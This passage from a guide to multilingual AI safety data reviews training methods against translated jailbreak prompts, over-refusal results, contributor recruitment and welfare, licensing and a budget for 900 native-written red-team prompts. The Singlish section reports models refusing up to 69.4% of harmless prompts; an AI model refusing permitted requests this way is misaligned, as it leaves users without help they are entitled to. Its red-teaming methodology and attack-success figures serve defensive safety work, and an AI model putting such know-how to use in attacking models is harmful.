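| Before training | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 16.8% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| SFT | 12.7% | 9.8% | 31.4% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 39.4% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 3.2% | 15.9% | 2.5% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

Training with DPO on 100 pairs per language halved the average rate but barely changed the rate in Swahili. MPO cut the Swahili rate by more than two thirds with the same pairs. DPO did better in Swahili on AdvBench-X, another set of translated harmful requests, where the rate fell from 48.6% to 18.2% with DPO and to 5.4% with MPO.

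The choice of model made an even bigger difference. DPO hardly changed the MultiJail average for Gemma 2 9B (from 11.0% to 10.6%), while MPO lowered it to 6.8%. Qwen2.5 7B started at 37.6% and was still at 30.3% after MPO. A hundred refusals cannot teach a model a language, and Qwen's Swahili rate fell only from 98.1% to 92.4%, largely because its answers were often unrelated to the prompt.

MPO's success may depend less on English than Zhao and colleagues suggest. When they replaced each pair's English gap with a fixed target of 1.58, average attack success fell to 5.1%, slightly lower than with MPO itself, and the model's conversation score stayed at its original 5.17 out of 10. Raising the target to 2 cut attack success to 2.1% but lowered the conversation score to 4.47. A moderate target therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, whether or not it comes from English.

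A later comparison confirms MPO's advantage in Swahili but not on average. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained Llama 3 8B with several methods on different data, which contained no Swahili. On MultiJail, the average fell from 21.2% to 8.4% with DPO and to 11.8% with MPO. In Swahili, it fell from 69.5% to 53.3% with DPO and to 14.9% with MPO. DPO also lowered the model's general knowledge score more, from 48.2% to 41.5%, compared with 47.9% after MPO.

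Neither comparison of MPO and DPO includes a test of over-refusal. This is a serious omission in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, because every preferred answer in their training data was a refusal. The model kept its general abilities, but the tests of those abilities contain few harmless requests that look harmful.

### More pairs or better translations

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of pairs per language. The gains shrank for every method as the data grew, and some comparison methods got worse with too much data. They conclude that improving the training signal helps far more than adding data.

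That seems right for translated data. But all the pairs came from one English dataset, so additional pairs probably repeated kinds of harm the model had already seen. The test prompts were also translations. Native-written prompts about unfamiliar scams might keep helping long after translated ones stop, and this experiment could not have detected that.

To test how translation quality affects results, the researchers translated the training data with small, medium and large versions of NLLB, an open translation model. MPO gave the best results with all three. The other methods' results varied considerably with the translator and were unreliable even with the largest one.

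Bad preference pairs can make a model less safe. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama on data translated by a language model, using DPO plus an extra term that rewards the model for reproducing the preferred answer. The average attack success rate rose to 34.5%, from 31.9% with no training, and was at least 80% in both Bengali and Swahili. With MPO and data from the same source, the average was 5.6%. The extra term may be partly responsible for the increase, since it trains the model to copy the translated refusals, including any mistakes.

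A team with a small budget should therefore have native speakers check the first 100 translated pairs before it translates another 1,000. At five minutes per pair, that is about eight hours of work for one person.

### Singlish and the need for harmless prompts

Lim and colleagues had a much larger supply of local text. They trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages, on posts from a Singaporean forum and from Reddit groups about Singapore. They used conversational templates to turn the posts into prompts. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe prompts using a list of harmful Singlish terms, and SEA-Lion's original answers were the bad examples. Singaporeans wrote the text inside the prompts but did not write requests to an assistant or choose between answers.

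The full training set had 25,000 examples, half of them with safe prompts. Besides SFT and DPO, Lim and colleagues tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. They tested each model on 25,000 other prompts from the same source and used the first version of LionGuard, a classifier for Singlish, to classify answers as toxic or not.

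| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO alone | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

The last column is the most useful for planning. The DPO model was trained only on unsafe prompts, because the safe prompts had one answer each and could not form pairs. It refused 69.4% of safe prompts, or 24.0% if it had been through SFT first. KTO also led to over-refusal when Lim and colleagues removed the safe prompts from its training data, so the lack of safe prompts seems to be the main cause. A team that uses DPO can include them as pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal, as Neuwinger and colleagues did.

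Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction in toxicity in their abstract, but their results show a fall from 50.5% to 8.7%, which is a reduction of 83%. The 99% seems to be the refusal rate. If the model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts and LionGuard classified 8.7% of its answers as toxic, at least 8.3% of its answers were refusals that LionGuard classified as toxic. Perhaps those refusals repeated a slur from the prompt, in which case the share of harmful answers could be lower than 8.7%.

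Lim and colleagues did not try fewer than 25,000 examples, so their study does not show that a language needs that many. Their test also measures abusive answers, not help with crimes. The clearest lesson is that harmful prompts make up only half of the examples a team needs.

### A guard model from 1,000 examples

Chen and colleagues trained ConsistentGuard, a guard model with 3 billion parameters, starting from 1,000 English examples. DeepSeek V3, a much larger model, wrote out the reasoning behind each example's correct label. ConsistentGuard learned to imitate this reasoning and then improved it through reinforcement learning. Finally, the researchers translated the examples into five languages with Google Translate. When the guard labelled an example correctly in one language but wrongly in another, they trained it to prefer the reasoning that had led to the correct label.

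The scores here are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe text. On a moderation test from OpenAI, ConsistentGuard scored 78.9 in English, 72.1 in Bengali and 73.3 in Hindi. GuardReasoner, a guard of the same size trained on 127,600 examples, scored 74.9, 70.5 and 72.1 in the same languages. On a second test, GuardReasoner was clearly better in Hindi, scoring 78.5 to ConsistentGuard's 73.8. The two guards were built on different base models, so these results don't isolate the effect of data volume.

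The translated data contributed little. Only the final stage used it, and that stage raised the Bengali score by 1.0 point on the first test and 0.6 on the second. The figure of 1,000 also counts only the seeds, not the translations or the model-written reasoning. It is encouraging for a team that wants a filter, but it is not a target for training an assistant.

### Methods that need no answers in the target language

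In a language that few models write well, answers are harder to produce than prompts. Several recent methods avoid needing answers in that language by using the refusals a model already gives in English.

Qin and colleagues do this with self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. For example, the teacher receives a harmful prompt in Bengali, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student receives only the Bengali prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, with more weight on tokens where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs.

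The training prompts were the English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali versions from XSafety, a professionally translated test set. Qin and colleagues tried training on student-written text and on teacher-written text. With the student's text, the average attack success rate against Llama 3 8B on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, the rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%.

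Qwen3 8B did much worse in Swahili, where the teacher's text gave the better result but only reduced the rate from 94.9% to 63.8%. The remaining 63.8% was made up of 57.1% invalid answers, meaning unnatural or irrelevant ones, and 6.7% harmful answers. Self-distillation needs good translations of the prompts and a model that is already safe in English and can write the target language. Qin and colleagues put its data cost at $0, compared with $1,200 for having GPT-4o write preference pairs, which is a minor saving for a project that pays native speakers.

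*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a consistency loss to safety training, which pushes the model towards similar internal states for translations of the same prompt. The method needs translated prompts. According to Qin and colleagues, it needs no answers in low-resource languages but still relies on English ones. Similar internal states do not guarantee similar refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested two older methods that align languages internally to improve general ability. One left the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B almost unchanged, at 30.2%, and the other raised it to 49.8%.

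*Who Transfers Safety?* switches neurons off and measures how much the model's output changes, to find "safety neurons" that matter a great deal for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. It then trains only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the model's parameters, so that the model will also use them for prompts in other languages.

In the main version of this method, the researchers translated both the 802 prompts and the refusals into the target language. They also repeated the training, leaving out one language each time. Without any Bengali data, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B in Bengali fell from around 70% to 12.8% on AdvBench-X and 15.2% on MultiJail. Including translated Bengali examples lowered the rates further, to 0.6% and 6.0%, but most of the improvement came without them.

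English examples alone gave results that varied by model. They cut the average rate on AdvBench-X from 30.2% to 7.2% for Llama but raised it from 7.8% to 42.9% for Gemma 2 9B. Even a small dataset can also do a lot of damage if all of the model's parameters are trained on it. Training all of Gemma's parameters on the multilingual data lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 79.0% to 12.9%, while training only the safety neurons left the score at 79.4%.

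In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) target connections between safety neurons in neighbouring layers instead of single neurons. For Gemma, they report a MultiJail average of 2.3% across five languages, compared with 3.3% for the neuron method. They still use 802 harmful prompts with refusals in each language to find the connections.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, do without a training run altogether. They calculate a change $\Delta W$ to the weights of the safety neurons by minimising

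$$\lVert X_{\text{harm}}\,\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

$X_{\text{harm}}$ contains the model's internal states for harmful prompts in a low-resource language. $D$ is the difference in how strongly the safety neurons respond to those prompts and to their English versions. The first term closes this difference, the second preserves the neurons' responses to harmless prompts, $X_{\text{safe}}$, and the third keeps the change small. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance among the three terms. Liang and colleagues also restrict the change to a small number of directions, and the problem then has an exact solution.

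The method needs translated harmful and harmless prompts, a model that is safer in English, and access to its weights. On 313 Bengali prompts, it reduced Qwen2.5 7B's unsafe answers from 98 to 60. MPO alone reduced them to 25, and the two together reduced them to 11. In Hebrew, the edit made two small Llama models slightly less safe, and one of them went from 39 unsafe answers to 46. The edit is therefore more useful as an addition to training than as a replacement for it.

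The tests of self-distillation, safety neurons and weight editing all used translated English prompts, so they provide no evidence about local harms. Self-distillation may also have trouble with these harms, because if the model does not recognise a *jeonse* scam even in English, the teacher's answers will train the student to help with it.

Native-written prompts would still be useful with these methods. A team can translate each one into English, add a short explanation of any local term, and see whether the model refuses. If it does, one of these methods may transfer the refusal to the original language. Otherwise, the team has to supply a good answer itself.

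### Planning ranges for three situations

The ranges below are for one language. They cover training data only, so test prompts come on top.

| Situation | Harmful prompts for training | Native speakers' main task | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, well-covered language | 100 to 500, translated | Checking translations | Evidence for the lower end, judgement for the upper |
| Model with weak coverage of the language | 800 to 3,000, translated or machine-written | Correcting several hundred pairs | Evidence from a few models and languages; the share to correct is judgement |
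| Mainly local harms | 300 to 1,000 native-written, expanded to a few thousand | Writing prompts and choosing between answers | Evidence that 100 seeds can help; the range is judgement |

For a strong model in a well-covered language, the lower figure comes from Zhao and colleagues, who got large improvements in Chinese and Arabic with 100 pairs per language. The upper figure allows for some badly translated prompts. If the model passes the initial test, it may need no new data.

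For weak coverage, the range is roughly from the 802 prompts per language in *Who Transfers Safety?* to the 2,889 in RefusEU. Both produced low attack success rates, the first in languages such as Bengali and Korean and the second in European languages, but there is much less evidence for a language like Twi. If the model mostly produces nonsense in the language, as Qwen did in Swahili, the team should change the model before collecting any data.

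The range for local harms is the least certain. The Aya project substantially reduced harmful answers to local prompts with 100 seeds per language, half of them local, but only in languages the model already supported. One way to estimate the number needed is to ask community members to list the harms that worry them, then multiply the number of harms by the number of prompts for each. For example, 15 kinds of harm with 30 prompts each would require 450 prompts. The figure of 30 is a guess at how many prompts would cover different wordings, pretexts and degrees of seriousness. A model can then produce more variants.

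In all three situations, the team should plan for about as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, preferably harmless ones that look harmful. The Singlish results are good evidence that leaving these out causes over-refusal, but the equal split is a rule of thumb. The share of safety data is also a matter of judgement, since researchers have had good results with 3%, 15% and about 25%. For example, 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless lookalikes and 9,000 ordinary examples would make 5% of the prompts harmful.

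A team can replace these guesses with its own measurements by collecting data in stages. It trains on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and tests each model on the same native-written prompts. With 300 test prompts and a failure rate of about 10%, the margin of error on each rate is about 3.4 percentage points, so smaller differences may be noise. If the last doubling made no clear difference, the team should look at the prompts that still fail and collect data on those harms, rather than add more of the same mix.

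## Recruiting, paying and protecting contributors

Writing 900 prompts takes a few hundred hours. For Spanish, a team could hire enough writers within days, but for Luganda or Twi, finding writers may take longer than the writing itself. The writers it finds will probably differ from most speakers of the language in age, schooling and dialect, and these differences affect the data.

### Why there are few people to recruit

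Online annotation platforms recruit workers for languages with steady demand, and most low-resource languages have had little. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) describes safety work outside English as thinner, partly because it relies on smaller pools of raters. A small pool gives each person more influence over the data. Even in Anthropic's much larger pool of crowdworkers, a small minority wrote most of the attacks. If a platform has only five Twi speakers, one person's view of what is offensive could shape a fifth or more of the dataset.

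Many people speak a language all day but rarely write it, often because their schools taught in another one. A project that accepts only typed prompts therefore gets most of its prompts from people who studied in the language, and their prompts may be more formal than what ordinary users type. Recording spoken prompts and transcribing them would bring in more people. But a voice can identify the speaker, so the team should delete each recording once someone has checked the transcript.

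Dialects divide the pool further. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) count 13 dialects of isiXhosa, a South African language for which they recorded eight speakers. When some speakers read numbers aloud in English, the researchers asked them to use isiXhosa. That made sense for a speech collection meant to preserve features of the language, but a safety team should let contributors mix languages, because users will too.

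Teams that cannot find writers on a platform often turn to students, emigrants or themselves. Students are easy to reach through a university and know current slang, but they may know little about pension fraud or land disputes. Emigrants often have good internet access and less to fear from the government at home, but their slang and their sense of what is politically sensitive may date from the year they left. Researchers like Oppong and colleagues, who localised LoDNA's prompts themselves, understand the task best. But they also know which attacks tend to work, so they may write prompts likely to make the model fail instead of prompts people in the community would write. The team should record which group wrote each prompt so that it can check whether results differ between groups.

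### How the Amplify Initiative recruited experts

One of the few well-documented collections of harmful prompts in African languages comes from the Amplify Initiative, which Google ran with the AI lab at Makerere University in Uganda. *Amplify Initiative* (van Liemt, Baguma and colleagues, 2025) covers a pilot in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. Local researchers in each country recruited people with professional or academic knowledge of sensitive subjects, including nurses, teachers, religious leaders, bankers and lawyers.

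The project trained 259 experts in workshops and through an Android app, which unlocked the writing task only after the training. The experts then wrote prompts in sprints of two to four weeks. The app warned them when a prompt was too similar to an existing one, and team members who knew the language checked the results. In total, 155 experts wrote 8,091 prompts, averaging 58 words each.

That is about 52 prompts per author, and 60% of the people who received training became authors. The paper does not explain why the other 104 did not. Some may have dropped out, and others may have written nothing that passed the checks. At that rate, a team that needs 18 writers would probably need to train about 30.

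Over 60% of the 8,091 prompts were in English, and the rest were in six African languages: Akan, Luganda, Swahili, Chichewa, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin. Akan had the most of the six, with nearly 11% of the total, or slightly under 900 prompts, so none of them reached the Aya dataset's average of roughly 900 per language.

The choice of language also seems to have influenced the topics. Most English prompts were about formal sectors such as health, education and law, while prompts in African languages were more often about work, culture and religion, along with health. Professionals who use English at work may naturally write about work in English. A team that needs Luganda prompts should ask for Luganda and count only Luganda prompts toward its progress.

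Experienced professionals were hard to recruit because they were busy. The project instead recruited younger people with advanced degrees and at least three years of work experience, and the quality of the prompts dropped slightly. Some participants struggled with ideas such as implicit bias, and van Liemt and colleagues concluded that recorded training videos might not be enough.

The prompts show why local knowledge is useful. One in Chichewa states that greeting a person with albinism causes madness, a false belief that an English list of harms would probably not include. Almost 80% of the prompts involve misinformation, stereotypes or public-interest subjects such as health and law, so the dataset is better for finding false or demeaning answers than for finding ones that help with crimes. It contains prompts but not native speakers' judgements of answers, which a preference dataset also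 needs.

Rajab and colleagues' isiXhosa project was much smaller and collected speech, not safety data, but it shows how easily a small sample becomes skewed. Its eight speakers produced ten hours of recordings. The researchers found them through existing networks of transcription contractors and a form for interested people. They balanced men and women and accepted phone recordings so that nobody needed a laptop. Even so, six of the eight were born in the Eastern Cape, about six were in their thirties, and all had some education beyond secondary school.

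Neither paper's main text gives a rate of pay, which makes it hard for other teams to budget. Van Liemt and colleagues list money, certificates and authorship as rewards, and note that legal requirements in Brazil may rule out paying experts directly. Rajab and colleagues say only that their speakers received a fair rate. Relying on volunteers is risky, since those who checked MSafeTemp covered no African language.

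### What the work does to people

Most of the public evidence about harm to workers comes from Kenya, where companies hire people to label or moderate disturbing material full time. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME, describes people who labelled text for a ChatGPT filter. Much of the text described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or suicide in graphic detail. The lowest-paid workers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, according to BigDATAwire's summary of the investigation.

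The outsourcing company Sama employed these workers and billed OpenAI $12.50 an hour. The workers took home less than $2 an hour, under 16% of that rate, and the rest went to tax, overheads and any margin Sama made. A contractor's high hourly rate is therefore no evidence of decent pay, and a buyer should ask what the workers take home. The workers also described trauma and quotas, and their account of the counselling conflicted with Sama's.

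Koebler (2026) describes similar problems in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Koebler interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for a data labelling company and then worked a second job, sexting with strangers as the person behind AI sex bots. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, better mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Koebler writes that many labellers earn only a few dollars a day.

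Kenyan workers have also gone to court. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that they are claiming 120 million Kenyan shillings each, and that one claimant alleges abuse and intimidation by Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a wider dispute, partly over whether Meta can avoid responsibility for moderators because Sama formally employed them. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called in November 2026 for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing.

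Other outsourcing companies are also under pressure. In September 2026, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that a French union and two Kenyan organisations had served formal notice on the French company Teleperformance over its Kenyan subsidiary's treatment of staff. A team that hires through a contractor may be held responsible for working conditions, regardless of the contract's terms.

These accounts are a poor guide to how often a small safety project would harm its contributors. Someone who writes 50 prompts over a month sees a much smaller amount of disturbing material than a full-time moderator, and most of it is text. The reporters also looked for people with complaints, so their interviews cannot show how common the problems are. But judging may be harder on contributors than writing, because judges have to read whatever the models produce, while writers choose what to describe.

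### When the material concerns the contributor's own group

Local knowledge can make the work more painful. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator at Sama who saw friends' faces in the material after a few weeks on the job. Contributors who work with text will rarely see a face, but they may read about a massacre or a village they know, or come across a slur they have heard all their life. A Dalit contributor would probably be better than most people at judging answers to the Aya prompt about threatening Dalits, but may also have received such threats.

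Asking people to judge prompts that insult their own group adds to the harm they already face, but excluding them leaves outsiders to decide what counts as an insult to Dalits, for example. A reasonable compromise is to ask members of the targeted group to help define harm and check a small sample, if they want to, while others do most of the judging. They should be able to decline any subject without giving a reason or losing pay.

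Some contributors also risk punishment for what they write. In the Amplify pilot, some Ugandan participants worried about repercussions if they wrote harmful prompts about sexual orientation. Same-sex relations are illegal in Uganda, so the fear may have been sensible, and more training wouldn't remove it. Van Liemt and colleagues instead treat it as a possible source of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of.

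Public credit can increase this risk. Amplify rewarded people with authorship, and the paper lists its data authors in an appendix. Many people will want that credit, especially if it helps their careers, but a hostile reader could use such a list to find them. Contributors should choose whether to be named, and the published data should not link names to prompts. In a community of a few thousand speakers, a dialect, a profession and an age may be enough to identify someone.

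### Which protections are likely to help

This reporting doesn't compare protections with one another, so it provides little evidence about which ones work, but the complaints suggest where common arrangements fail. Counselling is of limited use if attending it makes workers miss a quota. Hourly pay and paid breaks avoid that conflict better than payment per prompt. A counsellor should speak the contributors' language and not report to their manager. Any confidentiality agreement should state that contributors may discuss the work with a doctor, their family or a union.

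The surest way to limit harm to contributors is to give them less harmful text to read. A team that begins with SFT needs no comparisons at that stage, so native speakers can start by checking refusals and helpful answers. When the team does need comparisons, it can use a guard model to find the most graphic answers and show judges only their opening lines, if those are enough to choose. Mixing harmful prompts with harmless ones also helps, and a safety dataset needs both.

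Before agreeing to take part, contributors should see a short, realistic sample from each category so they can decide which subjects to avoid. A warning about "sensitive content" gives them too little information to decide. They should also be able to change their minds later.

### Consent and ownership

Contributors can usually foresee that a company will test a model with their prompts. They are less likely to foresee that another model will turn one prompt into hundreds, as happened with the English seeds of MSafeTemp, or that strangers will download the collection years later. The instructions given to the Aya writers mentioned evaluation, but not that some prompts would become seeds for training data or that companies could use the whole set commercially. The writers may have agreed to these uses in a separate document.

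A consent form should ask for separate permission for testing, training, machine-written variants, commercial use and public release. It should also explain the limits of withdrawal. A team can delete a prompt from its own files, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded or easily remove the prompt's influence from a trained model. Giving contributors a final withdrawal date before each release is more honest than promising that they can withdraw whenever they like.

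Even when individuals consent, there is still the question of what the wider community should get in return. Lucas and colleagues warn that collecting more data in minority and indigenous languages can be ethically questionable without consent and a share of the benefits. Creative Commons summarised discussions in which participants complained that its most permissive licences sometimes help global companies profit from African language data while the communities gain little.

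Several groups have written licences in response. An early example is the Kaitiakitanga licence from Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand. Under this licence, the community is the guardian of its data and should benefit from it. *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) is mainly about a newer African licence, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL).

The NOODL licence has different terms for users in richer and poorer countries. Anyone in a country that the World Bank does not class as high-income can use the data freely if they give credit and share their own versions on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit chosen by the dataset's provider, such as money, computing power or training. The creators of a speech dataset in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers, were the first to use the licence.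 People who had worked on the dataset chose NOODL after a series of workshops where they discussed how to share the data.

As of April 2026, that was still the only dataset under the licence. Tarkowski points out that enforcement is uncertain and that the richer-country terms do not apply to China, where several leading AI companies are based. Enforcement would be especially hard for a small safety dataset, because it is difficult to prove that a company trained a model on a particular set of 900 prompts.

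The Esethu licence, which the South African company Lelapa AI developed for the isiXhosa recordings, has a narrower exemption. Non-commercial use, including research, is free for everyone. Commercial users need a separate agreement and pay a fee, which Lelapa waives for African companies. All the income must fund more data in isiXhosa or another African language.

Rajab and colleagues project that this income could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year, but their stated assumptions do not seem to support that. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months, this adds up to about 16% of the original cost, enough for 1.6 more hours at the same price per hour. The projection must depend on something the paper does not state, so a team should not count on licence fees to pay for its next round of collection.

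It is worth choosing a licence before anyone starts writing. Rajab and colleagues cite a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, but could not release them because no suitable licence existed. Many funders also limit the choice by requiring the public-domain terms known as CC0. A simpler option is for local organisations to own the data outright. The Living Library reports that the project's African partners own WAXAL, a dataset of African languages that Google supported.

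A community may also decide that it does not want the data to exist. The team can still use general safety data and test the model privately with people who agree to help.

### Whether to publish harmful prompts

Publishing a dataset lets others test their own models and check the original team's results, and it spares the next team from asking the same small group of speakers to write the same disturbing prompts. Van Liemt and colleagues published the Amplify dataset, although they acknowledge that people could misuse it.

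Prompts about ordinary crimes probably give attackers little new help on their own. Lucas and colleagues note that anyone can translate an English attack into a low-resource language with common translation tools. But some native-written prompts are harmful in themselves. For example, someone could copy a convincing rumour about an ethnic group from a dataset and post it unchanged in a group chat.

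The worse answer in a preference pair is usually more dangerous than the prompt, because it may contain a working scam message or usable instructions. A team can leave out the worse answers and publish the prompts and refusals. This makes the release less useful for DPO, but other developers can generate new answers with their own models and train on those.

Governments could also misuse the data. Lucas and colleagues count at least 22 countries that require automated content moderation, and warn that such systems can be used for censorship. A dataset that labels political insults by topic and target would be useful for training a censorship system. This risk is greatest for the languages of persecuted minorities, whose members may have the most reason to want safer models.

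NOODL and Esethu do little to prevent misuse, because their terms depend on where users are or whether they have commercial aims. A fraudster in a middle-income country could use a NOODL dataset for free. Controlled access addresses misuse more directly. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face, for example, lets dataset owners record and review access requests. This will stop casual misuse, but it won't stop someone who lies on the request form.

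A sensible default is to publish a description of the dataset and a few mild examples, give researchers access to the rest on request, and keep the final test prompts private so developers cannot train on them. Contributors should have a say in any wider release, since they and their neighbours would bear most of the consequences.

### What the 2026 language commitment requires

A team looking for money or partners may come across the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a 2026 joint commitment with about 60 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and UNICEF. The signatories want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI now serves poorly to be able to use it in their own language and voice within five years.

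The signatories plan to work on four things over the next year: open language data, honest measures of progress, working tools, and practices that protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty. The text does not require any particular signatory to spend money, support a given language or meet a deadline, and it does not mention red-team prompts or refusals. A team can cite it when asking Google or Microsoft for help, but it does not oblige either company to provide any.

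Ownership also remains a point of disagreement. The commitment calls for data under open licences that every builder can use, while NOODL and Esethu exist because their creators think equal terms favour the richest builders. Lelapa AI, which developed Esethu, signed the commitment anyway. Perhaps it expects the commitment's promise of data sovereignty to allow licences like its own.

The New Delhi Frontier Model Voluntary Commitments, also from 2026, are clearer about evaluation. They call on model providers to evaluate their models in multiple languages, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All*. But they are not binding either, and evaluation alone does not fund training data.

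### An illustrative budget for 900 prompts

The budget below covers 900 prompts in one language, written by native speakers. About half are harmful, and the rest are harmless prompts that resemble them. A model writes two answers to each prompt, and two native speakers each choose the better answer and mark whether either is harmful.

The wage of $12 an hour for every contributor is only a placeholder. It is close to the rate Sama billed OpenAI, but here the contributor receives the full amount, before tax. A team should find out what people with similar qualifications earn locally, and would need to pay doctors or lawyers much more.

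The plan assumes, based on the Amplify figures, that the team trains 30 people and 18 of them stay. Each writes about 50 accepted prompts and reviews and judges other people's. The minutes per task, rejection rate and disagreement rate are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 people, 6 hours each | 180 | $2,160 |
| Writing | 1,059 drafts, of which reviewers reject 15%; 15 minutes each, including an English translation | 265 | $3,180 |
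| Reviewing drafts | 4 minutes each | 71 | $852 |
| Judging answers | 1,800 judgements, 5 minutes each | 150 | $1,800 |
| Settling disagreements | A third judge for a quarter of the prompts, 5 minutes each | 19 | $228 |
| Paid breaks | 20% of the time spent writing, reviewing and judging | 101 | $1,212 |
| Time for counselling | 18 people, 2 hours each | 36 | $432 |
| **Total pay for contributors** | | **822** | **$9,864** |
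| Counsellor | 40 hours at $40 | | $1,600 |
| Local coordinator | Half time for 12 weeks, 240 hours at $20 | | $4,800 |
| Consent workshop and legal advice | Fixed sum | | $2,000 |
| Mobile data, transport and payment fees | $30 for each of 30 people | | $900 |
| Contingency | 10% | | $1,916 |
| **Total** | | | **$21,080** |

The budget comes to about $23 per prompt. Writing 900 prompts and making 1,800 judgements would alone take 375 hours and cost $4,500. The full cost is nearly five times as high, mostly because of training, coordination and support. The budget excludes researchers' salaries and the cost of running models, which is small for 1,800 answers.

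Each contributor spends about 28 hours writing, reviewing and judging, spread over four weeks at seven hours a week, which limits their exposure to disturbing text. Using five full-time workers instead would save on training, but it would expose each of them to more than three times as much of this text, and the data would reflect fewer people's views.

The project's total cost changes by a smaller percentage than hourly pay does. Cutting pay by five sixths, to $2 an hour, would reduce the total by only 43%, to about $12,000. Doubling pay to $24 an hour would raise the total to about $32,000. If each prompt took 30 minutes to write instead of 15, the total would be about $25,300.

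A pilot with three writers, 30 prompts and 60 judgements would cost about $400 in pay, most of it for training. It would replace several of these guesses with measured times and show whether people who have tried the work are willing to continue.

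## Writing the prompts and judging the answers

The team has to decide which harms to cover before anyone writes a prompt. Ganguli and colleagues gave their crowdworkers a few example topics and otherwise let them choose. When reviewers sorted 1,000 of the attacks using 20 topic tags, many ended up under "Other". The crowdworkers also missed some harms, such as malicious code, which nobody tried to get the models to write although the models' training data included Python. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of harms with open-ended writing.

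A community workshop can usefully start with participants describing harms they have experienced or heard about from relatives, before they see any list. The organisers then show them a standard list, and the group compares it with its own to find what each lacks. Local laws are another source, which Ning and colleagues consulted when building the crime categories of LinguaSafe. But a legal code is a poor guide where the law itself does harm. A list copied from Ugandan criminal law would class a gay teenager's request for advice as a harmful prompt.

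The instructions also affect what people write about. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations, all in English, between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Each person was asked for two conversations about anything, two about something tied to their values and two about something controversial in their community. The controversial conversations were more likely to bring up abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict, while the unguided ones tended to be about recipes and travel. A team that only asks for "harmful prompts" will probably get the harms that come to mind first. It makes sense to ask each writer for some prompts in an assigned category, some on a topic of their choice, and some about a harm an outsider would miss.

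### Instructions for the writers

Three of the rules in the sheet below come from Ganguli and colleagues, who told workers to keep to one topic, avoid obvious profanity and describe their plan before starting. The rest of the sheet is a suggestion.

1. Note in a few words what the person making the request wants and who could get hurt.
2. Write the request in your own language, as that person would type it. Do not start from an English sentence.
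3. Keep to one subject, and do not rely on swear words to make the request harmful.
4. Write a harmless request that uses many of the same words.
5. Translate both into English.
6. Would a foreigner who read your translation see the harm? If not, explain what they would need to know.
7. Skip any subject you would rather not write about.

Step 6 uses a question about a specific reader in place of the choice between "global" and "local", which confused many of the Aya writers. The explanation will later help whoever judges the answers.

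The harmless request in step 4 protects the model against over-refusal. For the landlord who wants to hide the loans on a building until the tenant has paid her *jeonse*, the twin could be a tenant's question about how to find such loans before paying. A second speaker should confirm that each twin is harmless, since many of MSafeTemp's machine-written twins were doubtful.

Ning and colleagues also graded every prompt by severity, from harmless requests that look risky (level 0) to serious crimes (level 3). A small project may not need four levels, but even a rough grade lets a team focus its judges' time on the most serious failures.

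### Script, spelling and dialect

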